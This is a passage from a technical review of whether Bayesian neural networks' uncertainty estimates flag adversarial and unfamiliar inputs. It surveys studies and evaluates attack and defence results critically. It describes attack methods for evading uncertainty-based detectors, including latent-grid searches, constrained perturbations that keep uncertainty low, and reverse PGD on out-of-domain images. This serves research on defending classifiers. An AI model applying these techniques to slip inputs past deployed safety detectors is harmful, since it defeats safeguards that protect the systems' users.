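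The dropout samples may all slope the same way because they stay near one mode of the posterior. Retraining from different starting weights might produce networks with slopes between $-1.5$ and $-1$, which fit the digits just as well. If such networks make up half the posterior, the correct mutual information at $t=10$ is nearly 1 bit.

### Searching the latent grid

Gal and Smith turned these gaps into an attack that produces garbage images:

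1. Encode a set of digits as points in the two-dimensional latent space.
2. Lay a grid over the space, including areas far from all the digits.
3. Decode each grid point and query the model for its uncertainty about the image.
4. Keep the points with low mutual information and sort them by their distance from the nearest training point.
5. Use the images from the farthest points.

The search needs no gradients, so it works for an attacker who can only query the model, and it still works when gradients vanish. Gal and Smith show three hand-picked results that don't look like any digit but get a high output probability.

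They also counted how often an attack on a dropout network produced a garbage image with an output probability above 0.9. The grid search succeeded 76% of the time and an untargeted fast gradient attack 60%. They generated only about 15 images, so the difference is two or three images and could easily be due to chance.

The method depends on the latent space having only two dimensions. A grid with 100 points per axis takes 10,000 queries, but with 32 dimensions, even two points per axis would take more than 4 billion. The attacker also has little control over what the images look like, so the search is useful for showing that gaps exist but not for disguising a particular 7 as a 1.

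### What an ensemble of dropout models repairs

As a remedy, Gal and Smith propose training several dropout networks from different random initial weights and pooling their samples. On the latent grid, this filled many of the gaps and brought the mutual information closer to HMC's. An ensemble of ordinary networks had larger gaps than the dropout ensemble, so dropout still adds useful disagreement. According to *VOLTA* (2026), Pop and Fulop also combined dropout with ensembling in 2018 for active learning, where a single dropout model had suffered from mode collapse.

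Gal and Smith also compared single dropout models with ensembles of four on MNIST and ensembles of five on photographs of cats and dogs. Lower values are better for the defender in the first two rows below, and higher values are better in the last two.

| Test | Single dropout model | Dropout ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST labels changed by MIM, budget 0.1 | 37% | 26% |
| MNIST labels changed by MIM, budget 0.175 | 91% | 79% |
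| Cats and dogs, AUC for detecting attacked images | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs, AUC for successful attacks only | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The ensemble did better in every row, but no row measures the gaps directly. The MNIST figures measure how often labels changed, not how uncertain the ensemble was about the 79% of digits it still got wrong. The cats-and-dogs test followed Smith and Gal's set-up. Feng and colleagues later found errors in the code for that set-up, so the test's AUC values may be unreliable too. The grid search against the ensemble would have been the most relevant test, but Gal and Smith give no success rate for it.

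### Confident errors at no extra cost

An attacker who wants a specific image misread can make low uncertainty a condition of the attack. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, look for the smallest perturbation that meets two constraints:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x+\delta) > 0.95 \quad\text{and}\quad u(x+\delta) \le u(x)$$

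Here $c$ is the classifier's confidence in the wrong class and $u$ is its uncertainty. The first constraint requires a confident mistake. The second requires the classifier to be no more uncertain about the altered image than about the original, so any threshold on $u$ that accepts the original also accepts the altered image.

The second constraint is hard to handle with a BNN, because its uncertainty changes abruptly from one input to the next. Grosse and colleagues therefore solve the problem on a Gaussian process classifier, which has a smoother decision surface, and then try the resulting images on a BNN. They used only two-class tasks and optimised the classifier on 750 examples, because Gaussian processes scale poorly with the amount of data.

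| Task | Average change per feature |
|---|---|
| Spam or ordinary e-mail | 0.008 |
| MNIST, 1 or 9 | 0.053 |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 0.030 |
| FashionMNIST, sandal or sneaker | 0.019 |
| FashionMNIST, trousers or ankle boot | 0.194 |

The attack caused the Gaussian process to make an error every time, although its confidence was often about 0.948, just short of the target. If the figures are root-mean-square changes, the attack changed the MNIST images of 1 or 9 by an L2 distance of about 1.5, compared with 8.4 for an FGSM attack at the usual budget. Turning trousers into ankle boots took about 5.4 by the same measure.

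Without the second constraint, the attack's average changes were 0.006 for spam, 0.053 for 1 or 9 and 0.029 for 3 or 8, so keeping the uncertainty low required almost no additional perturbation. But the two attacks altered slightly different pixels, and the uncertainty was lower with the constraint on every task except trousers or ankle boots. Grosse and colleagues infer that the classifier uses slightly different features for confidence and for uncertainty.

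The altered inputs also lowered the accuracy of an ordinary network, a BNN, and a second Gaussian process trained on other data. The BNN was usually uncertain when it was wrong on clean data or on adversarial examples made on an ordinary network with an attack by Carlini and Wagner. But it misclassified many of the inputs made with the first Gaussian process with high confidence and low uncertainty, and was unsure about some that it classified correctly.

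In the regression test by Arce and colleagues, by contrast, an attacker with a different dataset couldn't raise the variance. Confident mistakes may transfer better because the attacker can move a 3 towards the features that make an 8 look typical, and those features are probably similar across models trained on the same task.

The evidence from Grosse and colleagues is too narrow to support their conclusion that such measures can't serve as a defence. In a two-class task, an image that leaves one class can only move into the other. With ten digits, it might pass through regions where the sampled networks prefer several different classes. They also don't specify how they approximated the BNN's posterior, and they show the BNN's uncertainty as histograms without a detection rate. The later experiments by Feng and colleagues, which used ten classes and attacked the BNN itself, are stronger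 evidence, and in them HMC kept some ability to detect attacks on MNIST.

### Altering unfamiliar images until the model accepts them

A picture of the letter A needs no disguise to be misclassified by a digit classifier, since every answer the classifier can give is wrong. The attacker's only task is to make the answer confident. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, do this by running PGD in reverse. They take the model's own current prediction, $\hat y$, as the label and step down the loss:

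$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_k - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_k), \hat y)\big)\Big)$$

If the model weakly favours "4" for the letter A, each step makes it favour "4" more strongly. Choosing the class the model already favours most usually keeps the required change small.

Zeng and colleagues attacked four ways of estimating uncertainty. One was an ensemble, which they also tested with members adversarially trained at a small or a larger budget. The other three don't average over several trained networks. DUQ compares an image's internal features with a central point for each class, while DUE and SNGP put a Gaussian process on top of a network that extracts features. They trained the models on MNIST and tested them on letters from notMNIST, or trained them on CIFAR-10 and tested them on house numbers from SVHN. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each model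 rejected because its highest class probability was below 0.9. The attack budget was 0.1 for letters and 0.016 (about 4/255) for house numbers.

| Method | Letters, clean | Letters, attacked | House numbers, clean | House numbers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 44 | 26 | 53 | 43 |
| Ensemble, small training budget | 60 | 44 | 93 | 65 |
| Ensemble, larger training budget | 65 | 52 | 98 | 90 |
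| DUQ | 98 | 78 | 100 | 72 |
| DUE | 69 | 1 | 95 | 81 |
| SNGP | 80 | 17 | 90 | 2 |

The attack lowered the rejection rate in every case, almost to zero for DUE on letters and for SNGP on house numbers. No method was the most resistant on both datasets. DUQ resisted better than DUE and SNGP on letters, but it rejected only 4% of the house numbers at a budget of 0.063. The ordinary ensemble was overconfident even without an attack, accepting more than half of the unaltered letters.

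The ensemble results are less reassuring than they look. Zeng and colleagues attacked the ensembles with a single step and the other methods with ten, because the adversarially trained ensemble members had learned from single-step attacks. On house numbers, larger steps also made the attack less effective. The ordinary ensemble's rejection rate rose to 59% at a budget of 0.031 and 76% at 0.063, above its starting point of 53%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the best budget differs between datasets, but the best attack can't get weaker as the budget grows, because every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a large one. The rise must come from the search overshooting, so it isn't evidence in the ensemble's favor.

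Studies have found the same weakness in other detectors. In *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), up to 47.5% of altered unfamiliar images went undetected by a classifier trained to have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) attacked large pretrained models, which were then the strongest detectors. Small targeted changes easily made familiar images look unfamiliar to these models and unfamiliar images look familiar, although combining several detectors helped. Arce and colleagues lowered a variational BNN's entropy on letters until it nearly matched its entropy on digits.

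### Newer attacks and defences

Ordinary attacks can lower a modern model's uncertainty even when they don't target it. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports tests on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions. Three strong attacks with a budget of only 1/255 lowered both its accuracy and its predictive entropy on most of 16 datasets. CLIP isn't a BNN, but the result resembles what Feng and colleagues found when PGD pushed digits well past the decision boundary.

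Most of the defences train on attacked images. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) shows that several standard detectors fail under very small perturbations, and that its own training method, ALOE, improves detection under attack. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) points out that some earlier defences had passed tests that attacked the classifier instead of the detector. It trains a detector on unfamiliar images generated by a GAN, and describes the problem as far from solved. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) generates artificial unfamiliar examples from a network's internal features. It then trains the network to move these examples and familiar inputs towards separate stable points, so that the effect of a small perturbation should fade.

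*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains variational BNNs on random mixtures of attacks, including PGD+, which first causes an error and then lowers the entropy.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, propose a defence called ROSS that needs no retraining. It adds random noise to an image 25 times, scores each noisy copy with an existing detector, and takes the median. If the median indicates a familiar image, ROSS adds a bonus that is larger when the 25 scores are closer together, on the idea that scores are steadier around familiar images. ROSS uses a single ordinary network, so it measures sensitivity to image noise rather than the disagreement between weight samples that a BNN measures.

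On CIFAR-10, Stoica and colleagues altered unfamiliar images by up to 8/255 per pixel to make them look familiar. The AUC of four standard detectors fell to between 0.03 and 0.18, meaning they nearly always rated the altered images as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 photographs. With ROSS, the same detectors had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.59, a large improvement but only slightly better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the AUCs with ROSS were 0.38 to 0.45, still below chance.

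More noise gives more protection, up to a point, but makes the detector worse on images that nobody has attacked. For one of the four detectors, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was:

| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | Attack with budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

These figures may also be too favourable, because the attack targeted the underlying detector and not ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on a version with five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255, and it lowered AUC by about 3 points less than the standard attack. They take this as a sign that the standard attack is close to optimal. However, an attacker who knows the defence can still use the standard attack, so the weaker result shows only that the adaptive attack's search did not find the best available perturbation.

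### Why one gap is enough

A correlation or an AUC averages over many inputs, but an attacker needs only one that wrongly receives low uncertainty. Suppose a BNN gives high uncertainty to 99.9% of garbage images, which would be an excellent benchmark result. An attacker who tries random garbage images still has a 63% chance of finding one with low uncertainty within 1,000 attempts and a 99.3% chance within 5,000. Using gradients or a latent grid can make the search much faster. The attacker can then reuse the image for as long as the model stays the same.

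Averaging over attacks can hide failures in the same way. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports results averaged over six conditions, five with different attacks and one with none. This is a broader test than a single version of PGD, but a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar images in five conditions and only 5% under the remaining attack still averages 80%. An attacker who knows which attack that is can use it every time.

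Failing to find such an input is weak evidence that none exists. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of robustness guarantees, notes that many defences without a guarantee failed once researchers improved the search for attacks. The alternative is a mathematical bound that covers every permitted perturbation, including untried ones. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) defines a certified detector as one that raises an alarm for every perturbation of any clean input that is within the budget and changes the predicted class. A detector that always raises an alarm meets this definition, so an evaluation must also report the rate of false alarms on clean inputs.

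Even this guarantee applies only to perturbations that change the predicted class, whereas the attack by Zeng and colleagues strengthens the class that the model already favours. If the model classifies a letter A as a "4" with low confidence and the attack raises that confidence, the predicted class stays the same, so a certified detector may fail to flag the input.

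## Whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs when nobody is attacking

A network can make a confident prediction on an unfamiliar image even when no attacker has altered it. The ordinary ensemble that Zeng and colleagues trained on digits accepted more than half of the unaltered letters. In a BNN, the sampled networks can make different predictions for such images, but they may not. How much their predictions differ depends on the functions the network can compute, the prior, and the method used to approximate the posterior.

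### Ordinary networks grow certain far from the data

Most image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative values with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input far enough makes such a network certain about it.

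The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) in each. Multiplying an input by ever larger factors moves it away from the origin in a straight line, and it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logits (the raw outputs for the classes) change at constant rates. The gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others grows without limit, so the probability of its class tends to 100%. For example, if two classes have logits 2 apart and this gap grows in proportion to the distance from the origin, the network's confidence is 88% at the starting point, 98% at twice the distance and 99.995% at five times the distance.

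Dividing all the logits by a constant is a common way to correct overconfidence, but it only moves the problem farther out. If the constant is 10, the network reaches the same confidence at ten times the distance.

Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave differently, because they compute each logit from the input's distances to the training points. Far from all of these points, every logit is close to zero and the classes are about equally probable. Hein and colleagues give a formula for how far away the input must be for this to happen. For typical-looking settings with ten classes, the formula guarantees every class a probability between 9% and 11% once the input is 2.2 units from the nearest training point.

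The theorem about ReLU networks doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far an image can be scaled up. For images, Hein and colleagues propose a form of adversarial training. Half of each training batch consists of noise images, which PGD first alters to raise the network's confidence. The network then learns to give all classes the same probability on these images. They report much lower confidence on noise and on unrelated images, with a similar test error. The method needs no distribution over weights, but the designer has to choose the noise.

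### A Bayesian cap on confidence

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, put a Gaussian distribution over the weights of a ReLU classifier with two classes. The logit then has a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the averaged probability is approximately

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Far from the data, $m$ and $s$ both grow in proportion to the distance, so the fraction settles at a fixed value and the probability stops short of 100%.

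For example, let the mean be $2a$ and the standard deviation $a$, where $a$ grows with the distance. The plain network uses only the mean.

| $a$ | Plain network | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 84.5% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 94.4% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 95.9% |
| Limit | 100% | 96.0% |

The limit of 96.0% comes from the approximation, and the exact limit is 97.7%. Far from the training data, each sampled network gives a probability near 0 or 1, so the average probability approaches the share of networks with a positive logit.

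A cap on confidence doesn't guarantee high uncertainty. In this example, the BNN becomes more confident as the input moves away, and a user who accepts predictions with confidence above 90% would accept this one at any large distance. The mutual information in the limit is only 0.16 bits out of a possible 1.

The cap is low only if the weights vary a lot compared with their means. Kristiadi and colleagues prove a version in which only the last layer's weights are random. If those weights have a mean vector of length 2 and a variance of at least 1 in every direction, confidence far from the training data cannot exceed 96%. With a minimum variance of 0.01, the bound is so close to 100% that it is useless, although the actual confidence may be lower.

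The experiments used Laplace approximations and included problems with ten classes, which the theorem does not cover. One test used noise images with pixel values scaled up 2,000 times, and others used real images from unfamiliar datasets. The AUC measures how well low confidence distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

| Training data | Random weights | Mean confidence, scaled noise | AUC, scaled noise | AUC, real unfamiliar images |
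|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 100.0% | 0.00 | 0.974 (FashionMNIST) |
| MNIST | Last layer | 99.9% | 0.10 | 0.982 |
| MNIST | All layers | 55.6% | 0.97 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 98.7% | 0.11 | 0.958 (SVHN) |
| CIFAR-10 | Last layer | 17.4% | 1.00 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | All layers | 61.8% | 0.88 | 0.948 |

Kristiadi and colleagues write that all the Bayesian methods performed well on scaled noise, but the last-layer version failed completely on MNIST. Where the methods worked, the improvement was far larger for noise than for real images. The researchers had also chosen the width of the prior partly to lower confidence on ordinary noise images, so the noise test resembled what they had tuned for.

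Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig also proposed a way to lower the cap to 50%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) adds infinitely many more ReLU features in the form of a Gaussian process. The variance of the logit then grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square, so its standard deviation outgrows its mean. With a mean of $2a$ and a standard deviation of $a^{1.5}$, the averaged probability is about 58% at $a=100$ and tends to 50% as $a$ grows. One can add the extension to a trained BNN, and predictions near the data stay as good as before.

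### Between clusters of data

An unfamiliar input may also lie in a gap between groups of training points. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that two popular approximate inference methods can underestimate the uncertainty there in regression networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs.

With Monte Carlo dropout on the hidden units, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input, so on a line between two points it never exceeds the larger of the variances at the ends. Mean-field variational inference has a looser bound on certain lines, where the variance can't exceed the sum of the variances at the ends. For example, this bound holds on a line through the origin, at points closer to the origin than either end. If the variance is 0.01 at each of two clusters, it is at most 0.01 between them with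 dropout, and at most 0.02 with the mean-field method where its bound applies.

These limits come from treating the output weights as independent. Suppose two hidden units output $\max(0, x+1)$ and $\max(0, x)$, with output weights $c$ and $-2c$, where $c$ is random with variance $v$. The network's output is 0 at $x=-1$, $c$ at $x=0$ and 0 at $x=1$, so it is uncertain in the gap between $x=-1$ and $x=1$ but not at either end. If the two weights keep the same variances but become independent, the variance at $x=1$ rises from 0 to $8v$, while at $x=0$ it is still $v$. The approximation can lower the variance at $x=1$ only by making the weights less variable, which also lowers it in the gap.

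Foong and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points in a plane. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network both gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Variational inference and dropout gave no higher uncertainty there than near the data. This suggests that these two approximations, rather than the model, caused the low uncertainty between the clusters.

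Adding layers helps less in practice than in theory. With two hidden layers, both approximations can represent almost any pattern of uncertainty, but training doesn't find the right one. In deeper networks, their standard deviations in the gap were often still about ten times too small. Even when Foong and colleagues started variational inference from a solution with the right uncertainty, further training removed that uncertainty.

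They also used active learning to measure how much the problem matters in practice. The data described a naval propulsion system, with 14 measurements for each of 11,934 cases. Each model started with five labelled cases and gained 50 more, one at a time, always the case with the highest predictive variance. The table gives the error on test data. Always predicting zero would give an error of about 1.

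| Method | Hidden layers | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, infinitely wide | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field variational | 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Mean-field variational | 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing cases by approximate uncertainty was far worse than choosing them at random. The mean-field network kept selecting cases on the outside of the dataset and took none from the clusters nearest the centre.

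A better approximation doesn't have to be new or take much computation. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that a decades-old method, the linearised Laplace approximation, estimated uncertainty far better than mean-field variational inference in the gaps between regions of training data, though it is harder to scale to large networks.

### Why exact inference is not enough

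In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue that even a perfect posterior need not be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, despite HMC's success between clusters. In their thought experiment, a model can represent only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ everywhere, and the data come from $g$. Once there are enough data to rule out $h$, no model uncertainty remains, even far from the data. Neural networks can represent many more functions, but the prior still determines which of them stay plausible.

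To avoid errors from approximation, D'Angelo and Henning study infinitely wide networks. For regression, these are Gaussian processes with an exact posterior. A Gaussian process has a kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs depend on each other before any data arrive. With an RBF kernel, this dependence fades with distance. Take a prior variance of 1, a length scale of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a single training point. At a distance $d$ from this point, the model uncertainty is

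$$1 - \frac{e^{-d^2}}{1.01}$$

The uncertainty is about 0.01 at the training point, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. It starts high everywhere, and each observation lowers it only nearby.

The kernels of ReLU networks lack this structure, since their prior variance changes across the input space and they do not depend only on the distance between inputs. In a toy problem with two clusters, the uncertainty of an infinitely wide ReLU network followed the data less closely than that of an RBF kernel. Networks of ordinary width, sampled with HMC, behaved much like the infinite ones. Cosine units made the behaviour close to the RBF kernel's, much as sine units do in Gal and Smith's argument for optimism about their theorem.

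D'Angelo and Henning also trained infinitely wide ReLU networks on pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 images per pair. In one case, the most uncertain test digit had much higher model uncertainty than the least uncertain FashionMNIST clothing image. This shows that the uncertainties of the two groups overlap, but gives little indication of how often.

The prior over weights also affects uncertainty away from the data. In another toy regression, the network fitted the data well with two priors of different widths, but its uncertainty away from the data was very different. This is compatible with the earlier finding that the width of the prior hardly changes accuracy, because test images resemble the training images, so accuracy on them depends little on what the sampled networks do elsewhere.

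A prior that improves predictions can make uncertainty a worse detector of unfamiliar inputs. For example, one can use a periodic kernel when the data are known to repeat with a fixed period. In the example with one training point, the uncertainty then returns to about 0.01 after every full period, however far from that point. This confidence is justified if the data are truly periodic. In D'Angelo and Henning's test, the mean squared error fell from 0.029 with an RBF kernel to 0.014 with a periodic one. But the uncertainty no longer indicates that an input lies far outside the training range.

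Benchmarks on a few unfamiliar datasets can't cover every kind of input unlike the training data. D'Angelo and Henning therefore suggest generating inputs with low model uncertainty and checking whether they look like the training data. Such a search would reveal a region of low uncertainty that no benchmark included.

### When images are corrupted

CIFAR-10-C consists of the CIFAR-10 test photographs with noise, blur and other damage, each at five strengths. When Izmailov and colleagues tested their HMC samples on it, HMC was the worst of five methods. At the highest level of pixelation, the HMC network classified 44% of the photographs correctly, while a single ordinary network classified 69% correctly. On clean photographs, the HMC network was better by more than five percentage points.

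A follow-up by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traces the failure to weights that the training data do not constrain. In the simplest case, MNIST's corner pixels are black, so the weights attached to them stay as random as they were under the prior. Ordinary training with regularisation drives these weights to zero, so the network ignores the corners even if noise brightens them.

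The problem extends to any weighted sum of pixels that is constant across the training images. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are always equally bright. The data then constrain the sum of their weights but leave the difference as random as under the prior. If noise makes the pixels unequal, each sampled network multiplies their difference by a random number. Convolutional networks have the same problem with weighted sums of pixels within the small patches that their filters cover.

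Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise to MNIST digits along selected directions in pixel space. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least hurt the BNN's accuracy but hardly affected the ordinary network's. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. Rotating or shifting a digit keeps most of these regularities intact, and the BNNs handled such changes fairly well. But when fog was added, one convolutional BNN did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

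Ensembles largely avoid the problem because regularisation drives the unconstrained weights towards zero in every member. Variational inference and dropout are also closer to ordinary training than HMC is, and they too tend to give more accurate predictions here, even though they approximate the posterior more crudely.

These are mainly failures of accuracy, and the uncertainty may still have been useful. Mutual information probably rises on many of the corrupted images, as it does on a digit with brightened corners. But a warning about a foggy digit has limited value if an ordinary network classifies that digit correctly.

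Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior, EmpCov, that gives the first layer's weights a small variance in directions where the training images hardly vary. It made BNNs more accurate on most corruptions, often as accurate as ensembles. It probably also reduces disagreement about images that are unusual only in those directions, such as a digit with bright corners. If so, designers need different priors for classifying damaged images correctly and for flagging them.

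Some of the failure may be due to the sampling. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-examined the three HMC chains that Izmailov and colleagues released. One chain was less robust than the other two to every corruption tested, which would be unlikely if all three had fully explored the same posterior.

### Benchmarks on unfamiliar images

The HMC study also tested how well its CIFAR-10 network could detect images from other datasets. The score was the highest class probability in the averaged prediction, so it did not measure disagreement directly. The study compared it with an ensemble, the Mahalanobis feature-distance score, and ODIN, which rescales a single network's outputs and slightly alters the input. The figures are AUCs.

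| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

HMC was slightly better than the ensemble but took enormously more computation. The feature-distance method was better than both, especially on house numbers, which look nothing like animals or vehicles. An inaccurate posterior therefore doesn't seem to have been these detectors' main weakness.

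BNNs look better when there are few training images. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained BNNs and ordinary networks on 500 to 5,000 images and drew 500 weight samples for each BNN prediction. They tried entropy, mutual information, and scores computed from each class's logit averaged over the weight samples. The last column below uses the highest average logit across classes. All figures are AUCs.

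| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network, entropy | BNN, predictive entropy | BNN, mutual information | BNN, highest average logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 5,000 from MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 5,000 from MNIST | notMNIST | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
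| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | Places (scenes) | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

On MNIST, the BNN is much better than the ordinary network at detecting unfamiliar inputs. With 500 training images, part of this advantage may come from better classification, since the BNN got 92.6% of test digits right and the ordinary network got 84.2%. With 5,000 images, their accuracy was nearly the same (97.9% and 97.0%), and the BNN was still much better at detection.

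On CIFAR-10, Raina and Schmah find that the BNN has almost no advantage in predictive entropy, and that mutual information is nearly useless for scenes and textures. Both CIFAR-10 networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, and they built the BNN's prior around those weights, so its samples may have stayed too close together for their predictions to differ much. The highest average logit did best on all three datasets, but it doesn't measure disagreement between samples. Raina and Schmah also didn't compare the BNN with ensembles, so it is unclear how much of the benefit requires a BNN.

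The MNIST results seem to conflict with a warning from Izmailov and colleagues that BNNs can do worse than ordinary training when data are scarce. Five hundred images can vary in at most 500 of the 784 directions in pixel space, so at least 284 are unconstrained. But the warning is based on HMC, while Raina and Schmah used a simpler approximate posterior, which may well have been less affected by the problem.

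Many benchmarks that include "Bayesian" methods test only dropout and ensembles. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), for example, compares methods on brain signals and uses these two to represent the Bayesian approach, while noting that neither is strictly Bayesian. Results from such benchmarks may not hold for HMC or variational inference.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object more fundamentally that a classifier's uncertainty and the distance between its features measure something other than whether an input came from the training distribution. A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar but ambiguous digit, and an unfamiliar picture can have all the features that the classifier uses to recognise a 7. In their view, larger models, more data and a better representation of model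 uncertainty do not remove this mismatch. They add that generative models, which estimate how probable an image is, have fundamental limitations of their own.

When an input has a correct label among the classes, users may often care more about whether the prediction is right than about where the input came from. For example, a slightly unusual 7 needs no warning if the network classifies it correctly. This argument doesn't apply to a shoe, which has no correct label among the digit classes.

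### Large language models

Large language models have billions of weights, far too many for HMC, so researchers usually treat only a small set of added weights as random. These come from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. For a weight matrix $W_0$, LoRA trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, and uses $W_0 + BA$ in place of $W_0$. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

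A Bayesian version puts a distribution over $A$, $B$ or both. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes averaging the model's predictions over samples of these matrices, with the same $W_0$ in every sample. Some methods reduce the random part further. In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) use only about 1,000 extra parameters. They describe their model as the largest Bayesian language model to date, with four times as many base parameters as earlier work. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) randomly switch off individual components of $BA$ and report much better calibration with no loss of accuracy.

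Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports detailed results for tasks of the same kind as the fine-tuning data. Across six common-sense reasoning tests, its method had the highest accuracy on five and the lowest calibration error on two. On one of those two, the calibration error was 84% lower than with the single most probable set of adapter weights. In a next-word prediction test, the calibration error for the 5% most uncertain cases fell from 1.60 to 1.26.

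Good calibration on familiar tasks doesn't show that disagreement will rise on unfamiliar ones. A ReLU network can be well calibrated on its test images and still become certain on inputs far from them. As of 2026, the evidence for Bayesian language models is mostly about calibration on familiar tasks, and it doesn't settle how they respond to prompts unlike their fine-tuning data.

There is also a structural reason for doubt. If only $B$ is random, the sampled models can disagree in a given layer only through $Ax$, where $x$ is the layer's input. At rank 8, $A$ reduces 4,096 numbers to eight, so changing $x$ in any of at least 4,088 independent directions leaves $Ax$ unchanged and adds no disagreement in that layer. Other layers may make up for this, and if $A$ is random as well, changes in those directions can add some disagreement. But the last-layer BNN that was 99.9% confident about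 scaled noise shows that making a small part of a network random isn't always enough.

Unfamiliar inputs are also harder to define. A medical question may be unlike anything in the fine-tuning data but similar to many pages in the far larger text corpus used to train $W_0$. The sampled adapters might disagree about it even though $W_0$ alone would answer correctly. If $W_0$ leads to a wrong answer that no plausible adapter changes, all the sampled adapters will give that answer with the same confidence.

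## Whether a rejection rule protects a system

A rejection rule withholds the network's answer when the network is too uncertain about an input. It accepts an input $x$ if the uncertainty score $U(x)$ is at most a threshold $\tau$, and rejects it otherwise. A rejected input may then go to a person or a slower system, or be discarded.

The rule can wrongly accept an input, such as a shoe that the BNN confidently classifies as a 7, or wrongly reject one that the BNN would have classified correctly. Lowering the threshold reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong rejections.

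Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, describe the trade-off with two numbers. Coverage is the share of inputs that the rule accepts, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. In one of their examples, a small network classifies about 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If the rule accepts the 80% on which the network is most confident, the selective risk is only about 0.5%. The rule then accepts 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, with about 40 errors. The 2,000 rejected images include about 460 errors, but also about 1,540 images that the network classified correctly.

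### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

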